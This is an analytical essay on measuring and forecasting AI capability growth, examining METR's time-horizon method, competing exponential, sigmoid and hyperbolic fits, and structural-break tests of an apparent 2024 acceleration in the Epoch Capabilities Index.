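Here α is the model's ability, and all models share β and f. A fuller version lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and accounts for the tendency of repeated runs to give the same result. In the data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, whereas about 60% would have been if the runs were independent.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is barely harder for an AI than a 2-minute one. Nguyen and Fithian tested their statistical models on groups of tasks left out of the fitting, and their average predictions beat those of a standard logistic model on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest AI models, the methods give nearly the same results.

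On METR's chart, an increase in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 covers the same distance as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold. But the first takes much less improvement. Nguyen and Fithian estimate that a model with a 15-minute horizon is only slightly more likely to succeed than one with a 4-minute horizon on a task of any length.

Part of the line's smoothness therefore comes from the method. If ability rises steadily and tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty, the horizon should rise quickly through that range and then slow down. METR's assumption of a straight line hides this.

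The underlying growth in ability remains after the correction. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability estimates, α, and compared them with the logarithms of METR's horizons. The R² was 0.996, a closer match than the one between METR's horizons and Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons. Each model's ability estimate draws on its results across all the tasks, so a flat stretch in the middle has little effect on it. METR's chart therefore seems to record ability on these tasks accurately, though its vertical axis is only approximately in minutes.

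The longest tasks in this data take about 30 hours, and nobody knows the shape of the curve beyond that. If it has another flat stretch there, horizons could jump from days to weeks with little improvement in the models. If it becomes steeper, horizons will grow more slowly even if ability keeps rising at the same pace. This is a problem for any chart that adds longer tasks, as METR's November update does.

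The slope also depends on how the horizon is defined. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% changes it little, with a doubling time of 204 days instead of 207, but comparing models with people changes it a great deal. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

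The difference is partly geometric. People, like models, succeed less often on longer tasks, and the new horizon is the task length at which the human and model success curves cross. When two curves have similar slopes, a small shift in one moves the crossing a long way. If the human curve were 72% as steep as the model's, the crossing would move about 3.6 times as fast as the 50% horizon, which is the ratio between the two doubling times. Both rates are valid, but a forecast has to use a threshold defined on the same horizon as its rate.

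### Test tasks and real work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's tasks are unrealistic. METR accepts much of this criticism. The tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored automatically, while most jobs depend on other people and on knowledge built up over months.

Kwa and colleagues checked whether this affected the trend. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves. This is useful evidence about the slope, although even the messier tasks were scored automatically.

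METR also tested models on changes that its programmers had made to its own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' results matched predictions based on the contractors' times. A horizon of two hours may therefore correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of work for someone who knows the project.

Time horizons have also grown exponentially in other fields, though their lengths differ widely. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found doubling times of two to six months in science questions, contest mathematics and programming. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. The horizon for self-driving doubled more slowly, about every 20 months. In video understanding, how long a task takes people was a poor predictor of whether models could do it, so a time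 horizon may not mean much there.

Transformer also published a reply arguing that these comparisons can't confirm the trend, because the other benchmarks share its weaknesses. Many of their human completion times are guesses, their tasks are just as artificial, and AI companies train their models heavily for all of them. Keeping tasks private protects against leaked answers but not against this kind of training, because a company can buy practice problems in cybersecurity or machine learning without seeing METR's. The improvement on such tasks would still be real, but it would be a poor guide to progress on work that companies find harder to train for.

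METR's November update included some work of that kind. According to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are weak evidence about the rate of progress, because models could be improving quickly from a low level.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) challenges the slope most directly, by comparing extrapolated horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For the same models, the extrapolated 80% horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolated figure for the best models on 1 September was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate for its own work was about 12 minutes.

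Naam derived the 26.7 hours from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR did not measure it. The 33-fold gap could also have ordinary causes. If OpenAI measures tasks by the time its own engineers would need, the difference between contractors and maintainers could account for a factor of 5 to 18. Some internal requests may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% were impossible, a model would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.86, that alone would make its 80% horizon a fifth as long. Together, the two effects could explain the whole gap.

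Constant factors like these can't explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. But at METR's current rate, the horizon should only slightly more than double in those four months, and a change in the kind of work OpenAI's staff give to AI could easily hide a doubling.

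## Exponential, S-curve or singularity

METR draws an exponential through its horizon estimates, but other curves pass close to many of the same points. Analysts have used these estimates to argue both that growth is already levelling off and that horizons will become infinite on a date we can calculate. For AI models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects an S-curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing.

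### A sigmoid with its midpoint in the past

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted a sigmoid, or S-curve:

h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. A sigmoid grows almost exponentially at first, rises fastest at its inflection point, halfway to its ceiling, and then levels off. Kwa and colleagues had tried a sigmoid and put its inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper came out. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

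These errors must be in squared minutes, because the longest horizon in the data was under three hours. The sigmoid therefore missed by about 5 minutes on average and the exponential by about 18. But errors in raw minutes depend almost entirely on the newest models. Overestimating GPT-2's two-second horizon tenfold adds 0.09 to the sum of squares, while missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173-minute horizon by 10% adds about 300. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so on its scale the tenfold miss is much larger.

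The effect on the older models is large. METR's estimates on either side of the inflection date were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 for Grok 4, which implies a ceiling of around 200 minutes. A sigmoid with that ceiling and inflection date, passing near GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, would give GPT-4 a horizon of ten seconds or less in March 2023, whereas METR estimated 5.4 minutes. The sigmoid's value is about five doublings too low, but the error in raw minutes is too small to affect the score much.

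The comparison also favours the sigmoid in two other ways. Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to minimise the error in raw minutes, whereas METR fitted its line to minimise the error in logarithms. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter and is practically an exponential when its inflection lies far in the future, so it can always fit the same data at least as well as an exponential can.

Another result in the paper shows how much the fitting method matters. A more complex model built from exponentials had an error of 2,875, over eight times that of METR's line, even though the line is a special case of that model. The complex model scored worse because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the success or failure of individual runs and then judged it on horizons. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, and that they ran all their tests on the same data they used for fitting.

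Some evidence against the simple sigmoid predated the paper. In December 2025, METR published a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, well above a ceiling of 200 minutes, but the paper's 15 models did not include it. That estimate was too uncertain to rule out the ceiling, since METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives an interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes. About two weeks after the paper appeared, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly 12 hours. Even the bottom of its 95% interval, 5.3 hours according to Cotra, was above the ceiling.

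### A base component and a reasoning component

Ge and colleagues' main argument rests on a different model, which separates a language model's basic ability from the gains due to training it to reason step by step:

h = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Each component follows its own sigmoid, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for the base component and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base ability was levelling off just as reasoning arrived, and the gains from reasoning hid the slowdown. Once those gains level off too, growth would stop unless somebody finds another improvement of similar size.

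This is a reasonable account of how technologies develop, and it explains why a long exponential could end without much warning. Ge and colleagues also prove a theorem about a simpler version, in which ability is the product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points. Growth begins exponentially, slows as each component levels off, and stops after the last one. On a logarithmic chart, such a curve can only bend downwards. METR's horizons, however, have grown faster since 2023 than over the record as a whole. The fitted model can match this because its reasoning component starts partway through.

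The two-component forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens. Doubling every seven months from 173 minutes in November 2025 would give about six hours by that date, so both forecasts should have been near six hours. The later estimates are much higher:

- **February 2026:** about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.
- **May 2026:** METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with its warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.
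- **June 2026:** Claude Mythos 5 solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tested. In its pre-release evaluation, METR (2026) could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities with 38 of its hardest software tasks, but judged the advance to be roughly on trend.
- **November 2026:** about a working week for recent models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as reported by Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

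Both forecasts were therefore too low, and the one with a plateau was further off. Once the base component has flattened, the total can at most double after the reasoning component's inflection, which suggests a ceiling of about 11 hours, or somewhat more if the base was still rising. The November figure is a working week, or 40 hours. The comparison is rough because that figure comes from a new collection of tasks and, as Faisal notes, most of its human times are estimates. But those estimates would have to be more than three times too long to bring 40 hours down to 11.

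METR's original exponential would have reached only nine or ten hours by late November. This underestimate is evidence against a seven-month doubling time, but it doesn't show whether growth has followed a faster exponential or something steeper.

Ge and colleagues had described continued exponential growth as plausible and presented their model as an alternative rather than a rebuttal. The version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but the same stated aim of showing how fragile the exponential forecasts are. That argument has held up better than the model's curves. The paper also calls for better ways to evaluate forecasts.

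### A singularity from unequal treatment

The opposite claim came from an online analysis in 2025, after the release of GPT-5. It fitted a hyperbola:

H = A/(t₁ − t)^q

A simple feedback loop could make the time horizon H become infinite at a finite date t₁, the "singularity". If H grows at a constant percentage rate, dH/dt = kH and the curve is exponential. If the percentage rate rises in proportion to H, perhaps because better AI speeds up AI research, dH/dt = kH² and the curve is a hyperbola with q = 1. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. With a year left until t₁, the next doubling takes six months and the one after it takes three.

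An infinite horizon would mean that a model's success rate stays above 50% no matter how long the task is. This would not require infinite ability, and the model would not necessarily be superintelligent.

The analyst reported that the hyperbola fitted METR's data better than an exponential. A reader who checked the code found that the analyst had fitted the hyperbola to the raw horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, and then compared the errors on the raw horizons. When the reader fitted both to the raw horizons, the exponential had the lower total error, 0.107 against 0.141 for a hyperbola with q = 2. Both curves had two free parameters, so neither had an advantage in flexibility. The analyst agreed and corrected the post.

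The same mismatch that favoured a plateau in Ge and colleagues' comparison had earlier favoured a singularity. In both cases, the exponential was fitted on one scale and compared with the alternative on another.

Fitting the exponential to raw horizons describes recent models well but old ones badly, because the old ones barely affect the fit. The reader's version doubles every four and a half months and reaches one hour in late February 2025, which closely matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Extended back to 2019, it gives GPT-2 a horizon of about a twentieth of a second instead of two seconds. An analyst who cares only about the next year might accept that error, but fitting to raw horizons is a poor way to choose between curves for the whole record.

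### Four curves and their crossing dates

A more careful comparison appears in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis that avoids fitting a curve to horizons altogether. It uses an item response model, like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index but with individual tasks in place of benchmarks. Each task has a difficulty and a slope. Difficulty rises on average with the logarithm of human time, plus a random part, because tasks of the same length can be unequally hard. Each AI model has an ability, which depends on its release date through one of four curves:

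- A straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth in horizons.
- A quadratic, which accelerates.
- A power law, which can bend either way.
- A saturating curve with a ceiling.

The reanalysis estimates all its parameters together from the results on each task, so it tests all four curves in the same way. It scores each curve by leave-one-out prediction, which predicts each result from all the others and sums the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the actual results. The four totals differed by at most about six points, and the curves' predicted probabilities were almost equally accurate.

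The table gives the average estimate of when the 50% horizon will reach one month and 125 years, with 95% intervals in brackets. The 125-year threshold comes from a forecast of when AI could automate coding.

| Curve for ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
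| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic give dates that differ by 10 months for the first threshold and by 31 months for the second. Each interval assumes its own curve is correct, so none includes the uncertainty about which curve to use. The intervals are also too narrow because the reanalysis treats the human times as exact.

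Near-equal scores are weaker evidence of a tie than they seem. When the method leaves out one result, it keeps the same AI model's results on other tasks, which already reveal most of that model's ability. The score therefore measures how well a curve fills gaps in existing data, not how well it predicts future models. A better test would fit each curve to models released before some date and score it on later ones, although with so few models, even that might not distinguish the curves.

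A METR researcher replied that some of the curves would probably fit badly if the data went back to GPT-2, and guessed that the straight line and a power law bending slightly upwards would fit best. The author then refitted all four curves to the longer record, and their scores differed by only about three points. But the older models added a visible kink that no single smooth curve followed well.

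The data gave some information about the shape of the curve. The power law could have bent downwards, but the fitted curve bent upwards, so there was no sign of slower-than-exponential growth. The author also tried a curve with a singularity. The estimated date hardly moved from the range assumed at the start, which means that the data contained almost no information about whether or when a singularity would occur.

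Raising the required success rate to 80% means also choosing which tasks the 80% applies to, and that choice can matter more than the choice of curve. It can apply to a task of average difficulty for its length, or to a task of that length picked at random. The second standard is harder to meet, because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than very easy ones raise it. With a straight line, models reach one-month tasks in February 2029 on the first definition and October 2030 on the second. Switching from the straight line to the quadratic on the first definition moves the date by only a year.

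The size of the gap between the two definitions is disputed. The reanalysis put it at about a factor of ten for current horizons. A statistician working with METR had built a similar model and, using the random-task definition, got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's published ones. The results probably disagree because the reanalysis included tasks whose human times are only expert guesses, so errors in the guesses look like real differences in difficulty.

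### Why early data cannot fix a ceiling

The saturating curve could score as well as the others because the early part of an S-curve contains very little information about its ceiling. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting an S-curve, since small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

Suppose a horizon starts at one minute and at first doubles every period. If it follows a logistic curve with ceiling K, its value after t periods is

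h(t) = K × 2ᵗ/(K − 1 + 2ᵗ)

The table compares a ceiling of 1,000 minutes, about 17 hours, with one of 100,000 minutes, about 42 working weeks.

| Period | Ceiling of 1,000 minutes | Ceiling of 100,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 (latest measurement) | 204 | 255 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,014 |
| 12 | 804 | 3,935 |
| 14 | 943 | 14,078 |

The curves stay within about 6% of each other up to period 6. They separate only at the last measurement, where they differ by a quarter, although one ceiling is a hundred times the other. If an analyst somehow knew the starting point and early growth rate exactly, a last measurement of 180 minutes would imply a ceiling of 10 hours, 250 minutes would imply a ceiling of 177 hours, and 256 minutes would imply no ceiling. METR's revised interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes around an estimate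 of 320, which is far too wide to tell these cases apart.

An S-curve is hard to distinguish from an exponential even at its inflection point. By then it has fallen only one doubling below the exponential it started on, as the first column has by period 10, and a single noisy estimate can easily be wrong by that much. It takes several models on the flatter part of the curve to show that growth has slowed.

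Saturation flattens other benchmark scores and can also create a false ceiling in time horizons. If few tasks take longer than a day, the measured horizons of stronger models will bunch up near the longest tasks, and a sigmoid fitted to them will level off there. METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours reduces this risk, but heeding it leaves out evidence from the range where the trend might bend.

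### "All exponentials eventually become sigmoids"

People who doubt the extrapolations often cite the rule that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) accepts the rule but objects that it doesn't show when growth will slow. For example, an epidemic must slow when it runs out of people to infect, but that fact alone doesn't show whether the peak is a week or a year away.

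Alexander gives three examples of forecasters who expected a trend to bend too soon. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters repeatedly predicted the same for solar installations. The third is Ge and colleagues' paper, whose curve the next model overshot. These cases show the mistake is common, but Alexander picked them because the forecasts failed, so they can't show how often predictions of a plateau are wrong. In his counterexample, the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h, because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

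That history resembles Ge and colleagues' model, in which one technology takes over as another reaches its limit. The underlying disagreement is whether AI developers will keep finding successors, which we can't determine by fitting a curve to past horizons.

For someone who knows nothing about the causes of a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. If the trend has lasted T years, a simple version of the rule gives the chance that it ends within the next s years as

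s/(T + s)

Alexander dates the era of scaling up AI from 2019, so T is 7. The era is then expected to last a median of seven more years, and the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as the trend. If the trend is the faster growth that some analysts date from 2024, T is only about two years, and the chance that it ends within the next two years rises to about a half. Lindy's Law therefore supports the claim that AI will keep improving more strongly than it supports any particular doubling time. It also assumes that we are observing the trend at a random point in its life, which is doubtful if people start plotting a quantity only after it has grown impressively.

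Alexander thinks sceptics should either offer a model of what drives progress or explain why they reject this default. That seems right, and the same standard applies to people who expect a singularity. The argument from limits on training compute meets it, because it ties a slowdown to measurable costs and chip supply and gives rough dates.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after METR's January revision, forecast that horizons, then growing about tenfold a year, would grow more slowly in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizable part of spending on compute. Developers can increase spending on reinforcement learning much faster than their total budgets while it is a small share of the total, but only about as fast once it is a large share. The 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November update shows no slowdown yet, though the forecast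 has another year to run.

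## The acceleration of 2024

Most analysts who see a recent change in the pace of AI progress see an acceleration in 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

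For the ECI claim, Epoch AI started with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a new record. It then fitted two straight lines that had to meet, trying 5,000 dates for the meeting point. The date with the smallest squared error was 8 April 2024, with slopes of 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the improvement in fit has to be larger than chance would usually produce to count as evidence of an acceleration.

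### Testing for a break

The standard test for a break at a known date comes from the economist Gregory Chow, who published it in 1960. The analyst fits one line to the whole record, fits separate lines before and after the date, and compares the two sums of squared errors, S₁ and S₂:

F = ((S₁ − S₂)/q) / (S₂/(n − k))

Here n is the number of points, k is the number of coefficients in the version with the break, and q is how many of those the break added. A large F means the break reduced the errors by more than extra coefficients normally would.

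Epoch AI did not report F, but its other statistics imply sums of squared residuals of about 237 for one line and 138 for two. The two lines have to meet, so the break adds only one coefficient, the change in slope, and F is about 10. If someone had named 8 April 2024 as the break date in advance, the 5% threshold would have been 4.6, and an F of at least 10 would have occurred by chance less than 1% of the time.

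Nobody named the date of the ECI break in advance. Richard Quandt proposed in 1960 that an analyst who doesn't know the date should compute the test for every candidate date and take the strongest result. The strongest of many results is often high by luck, so it needs a higher threshold, which Donald Andrews worked out in 1993. For one changing coefficient in a long series, the threshold rises from 3.8 to about 9. The ECI break only just passes by Andrews's standard. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method in 1998 to several breaks at unknown dates.

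Even that standard is not quite right, because these thresholds assume data without a trend. Timothy Vogelsang calculated separate thresholds for breaks in a trend, which depend on whether the series has a unit root. Perron and Tomoyoshi Yabu later devised a test that works in either case. Nobody appears to have applied it to the ECI. Someone has applied Quandt's search to AI data informally, in a forum comment about the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

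The evidence for an acceleration is much weaker if the ECI frontier has a unit root. Before the break, from the first of the 17 models to the version of GPT-4 Turbo released on 9 April 2024, the frontier rose 9.9 points a year. After it, from that version to the last model, the frontier rose 16.6 points a year. The difference is 6.7 points a year, but if the frontier is a random walk with drift, the size of the individual jumps implies a standard error of about 7. On this crude calculation, a random walk with constant drift could easily have produced the acceleration.

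Most of that uncertainty comes from the years before the break. The frontier jumped by almost 9 points with GPT-3.5 in March 2022, but rose by less than 1 point in the year after GPT-4. The early scores are also imprecise. The interval for DeepMind's Gopher, the first model in the series, runs from 82 to 110, and Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023.

If the record starts with GPT-4 instead, the same calculation gives a difference of about three standard errors. But that starting point leaves out the jump to GPT-4 and keeps the quiet year that followed, which makes the earlier pace look slower than it was.

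### What a penalty for extra parameters can do

Epoch AI chose between one line and two with information criteria, which reward a close fit and charge for every parameter. The stricter of its two was the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = n ln(S/n) + k ln n

S is the sum of squared errors, k now also counts the break date, and the model with the lower BIC is preferred. With 17 points, each parameter adds ln 17, or 2.8, to the BIC. The break requires two more parameters, the change in slope and the date, which together add 5.7. But it lowers the first term by 9.2, so the broken line has the lower BIC by about 3.5.

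Epoch AI translates this into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning the data are 5.7 times as probable under the broken line as under a single line. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now give the break about an 85% chance, or 59% if they initially thought a single line four times as likely.

The BIC penalizes extra parameters, which keeps an analyst from preferring two lines just because they fit better. It doesn't replace Andrews's correction, because it penalizes the break date as one ordinary coefficient, and searching over dates gives the model more freedom to fit noise than one coefficient would. It also assumes independent errors, which a frontier series doesn't have, and it can only rank the models the analyst thought to include. Epoch AI had not yet compared its broken line with smooth exponential growth.

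To see how much the result depended on particular models, Epoch AI resampled its data 2,000 times with replacement. The broken line had the better BIC in about 80% of the samples. A similar exercise gave 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date.

An online analysis tried a variant of this on METR's record-setting models. It removed a random 20% of the points, refitted one line and two, and repeated this a few thousand times. Two lines usually won on BIC. When a commenter predicted that the date of the bend would vary by several months, the analyst published the spread:

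| Share of runs with an earlier break | Date of the break |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2023.00 (start of January 2023) |
| 25% | 2024.14 (late February 2024) |
| 50% | 2024.31 (late April 2024) |
| 75% | 2024.35 (early May 2024) |
| 95% | 2024.36 (mid-May 2024) |

Half of the dates fall within eleven weeks, with a long tail of earlier ones. The test makes the date look more certain than it is, because any two runs share most of their data. For a simple average, dropping a fifth of the points produces a spread only half as wide as the true uncertainty. Epoch AI dates the bend in METR's horizons to October 2024, at least five months later than 95% of the dates from these runs. The two analyses may have used different sets of models, but a well-determined date shouldn't depend much on which models are included.

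### Predicting models that the curves had not seen

A stronger test is to fit each curve to the early models and see how well it predicts the later ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this in April for four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML, a test in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems

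Epoch AI compared eight curves. One was a straight line, another was a line with at most one bend, and a third fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models. The other five curved upwards, ranging from a very gentle acceleration to a hyperbola. For each measure, Epoch AI fitted the curves to the models released up to some date, predicted the later ones, then added another model to the fitting data and repeated the process. It ranked the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the following six months.

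Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways. One filled in daily values between records, so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four.

Progress accelerated on three of the four measures. For these, the two separate lines predicted best overall, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and then a trend two to three times as steep. Several of the upward curves also predicted well on individual measures, so the precise growth rate remains uncertain. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

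Successful prediction is better evidence than a close fit to past data. But some of the separate lines' success depends on hindsight, since nobody forecasting in June 2024 knew there would be a second kind of model to draw a line for. Epoch AI also did not allow the five curves to bend downwards, so only the two versions made of straight segments could have shown a slowdown.

The WeirdML result has two possible explanations. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their training on the test's conditions, which allow a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other possibility is that the index covers too little time before reasoning models, only about a year, to reveal a change in the trend.

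### A bend in spring or a jump in September

Epoch AI updated the two ECI lines with data from 1 September 2026. Record-setting reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. The line for other models, which runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises 6 points a year. On 12 September 2024, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at 6 points a year.

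A forecaster has to treat the jump and the steeper slope differently. The jump is a level shift that moves every later date forward once, while the slope keeps widening the gap between the older line and the reasoning line. By the end of 2026, the reasoning line reaches 170 points, and the older line would have reached about 147.

The jump may also explain why Epoch AI's earlier analysis found a break in April, five months before there were any reasoning models. That analysis used two lines that had to meet. If the real series jumped in September and then rose faster, such lines can fit it only by meeting before the jump. The two updated lines, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024. Epoch AI's choice of curve alone could therefore make a sudden change in September look like a gradual one in the spring.

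The scores for non-reasoning models complicate this explanation. The highest score among them rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, but by 10 points in the next ten and a half months. The line of 6 points a year averages a year of little progress with a year of fast progress. So something had changed by the middle of 2024 even among models that Epoch AI doesn't count as reasoning models.

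Part of the answer may be that reasoning models and other models are not cleanly divided. As Epoch AI points out, developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer over the same few months, and some of this could have improved models that didn't produce long chains of reasoning. The frontier may also have sped up because different companies were setting the records.

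### Whose acceleration it was

In November 2026, nostalgebraist split the ECI frontier by company in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024, and for a while its trend was practically the same as the industry's. Anthropic's progress did not speed up that year. Its acceleration came in late 2025 and also roughly doubled its pace.

Epoch AI's published scores largely support this. OpenAI made ten of the 13 reasoning models that set records up to June 2026. The table gives each company's best score at the start and end of a period.

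| Company | Period | Best score | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 – August 2024 | 126.2 to 129.1 | 2 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 – April 2026 | 136.6 to 161.7 | 16 |
| Anthropic | July 2023 – September 2025 | 119.5 to 146.9 | 12 |
| Anthropic | September 2025 – June 2026 | 146.9 to 162.5 | 22 |

OpenAI's change looks much larger than a doubling because this record begins with GPT-4, which was far ahead of its time. OpenAI's earlier pace was about 4 points a year when measured from GPT-3.5. Anthropic's later figure depends heavily on one model, Claude Fable 5. If the period ends with Claude Opus 4.8, released 12 days earlier, the pace is 16 points a year instead of 22.

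Google doesn't fit a pattern of one doubling per company. Its best score rose 13 points a year from May 2023 to December 2024, 19 a year over the next eleven months, and then 5 or 6 a year until August 2026.

The frontier can also speed up when no company does. Suppose that two laboratories progress at constant rates, and the slower one starts ahead:

| Year | Lab A (6 points a year) | Lab B (14 points a year) | Best score |
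|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 104 | 120 |
| 1 | 126 | 118 | 126 |
| 2 | 132 | 132 | 132 |
| 3 | 138 | 146 | 146 |
| 4 | 144 | 160 | 160 |

Growth in the last column jumps in year 2, from 6 points a year to 14. The column accurately describes the best available model, but no discovery in year 2 caused the jump, since Lab B had been improving at the same rate all along. The highest of several straight lines can bend upwards but never downwards, so a frontier drawn from many companies improving at steady rates will tend to show accelerations.

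Something like this seems to have happened in the spring of 2024. OpenAI's best score had barely moved since GPT-4, while Anthropic's was rising by about 12 points a year from a lower start. Anthropic took the record narrowly with Claude 3 Opus in February and again with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. That may explain some of the early bend, but not the rise in September, when OpenAI's best score was more than 7 points higher than it had been five weeks earlier.

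Totals can mislead in the same way as records. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic about 10 times. If one company starts with 80% of revenue and grows 3.5 times a year, and another starts with 20% and grows 10 times a year, their total revenue grows 4.8 times in the first year and 6.2 times in the second, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

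If each company gets one large gain from reinforcement learning, at a different time, the industry's frontier may speed up more than once even if no company does. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic's later break in trend is the same gain arriving late. METR, by contrast, thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which says Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) suggests a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before.

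### Whether the scales share an artifact

The ECI and METR's horizons both sped up in 2024, so they seem to confirm each other, but one critic of these scales objects that they may share a distortion. Around 2024, developers began to train models intensively on mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, and at about the same time researchers released many benchmarks that test those skills. If training and tests both shift toward the same skills, measured progress can speed up even if general ability doesn't improve any faster.

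The two-laboratory effect can also occur with skills in place of companies. Suppose that reasoning skills improve by 14 points a year and all other skills by 6. An index that weights them equally rises by 10 points a year. If new benchmarks raise the weight of reasoning to 90%, the index rises by about 13 points a year, although neither kind of skill is improving faster than before.

The critic finds some support for this in the ECI's own estimates. Benchmarks released since 2024 separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones do, as one would expect if they were better matched to what the new models had learned. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, separates models less sharply. (That fits Epoch AI's explanation equally well, so it doesn't help to choose between them.)

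The mathematics index accelerated even though it covers only one subject, so a shift from other subjects towards mathematics can't be the reason. But it too combines an older benchmark with newer ones that distinguish better between models, and that change could have contributed to the acceleration.

A more specific version of the objection applies to METR's horizons. METR combined a set of very short software actions, which make up roughly the easiest quarter of the tasks, with a set of longer tasks. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, overall scores should rise faster once they pass about 25%, even if ability grows steadily. That would bend the horizon trend too, because the horizon closely follows the overall score.

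METR's scores, which Epoch AI reproduces alongside its ECI data, are evidence against this explanation for the 2024 acceleration. GPT-4 had already scored 36% in March 2023, well beyond the join. The record then rose by only 4 percentage points in eight months, to 40% in November. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it rose from 48% to 75%, or about 19 points a year. Both the slow and fast periods are therefore beyond the join, although it may still exaggerate the contrast with the years before GPT-4.

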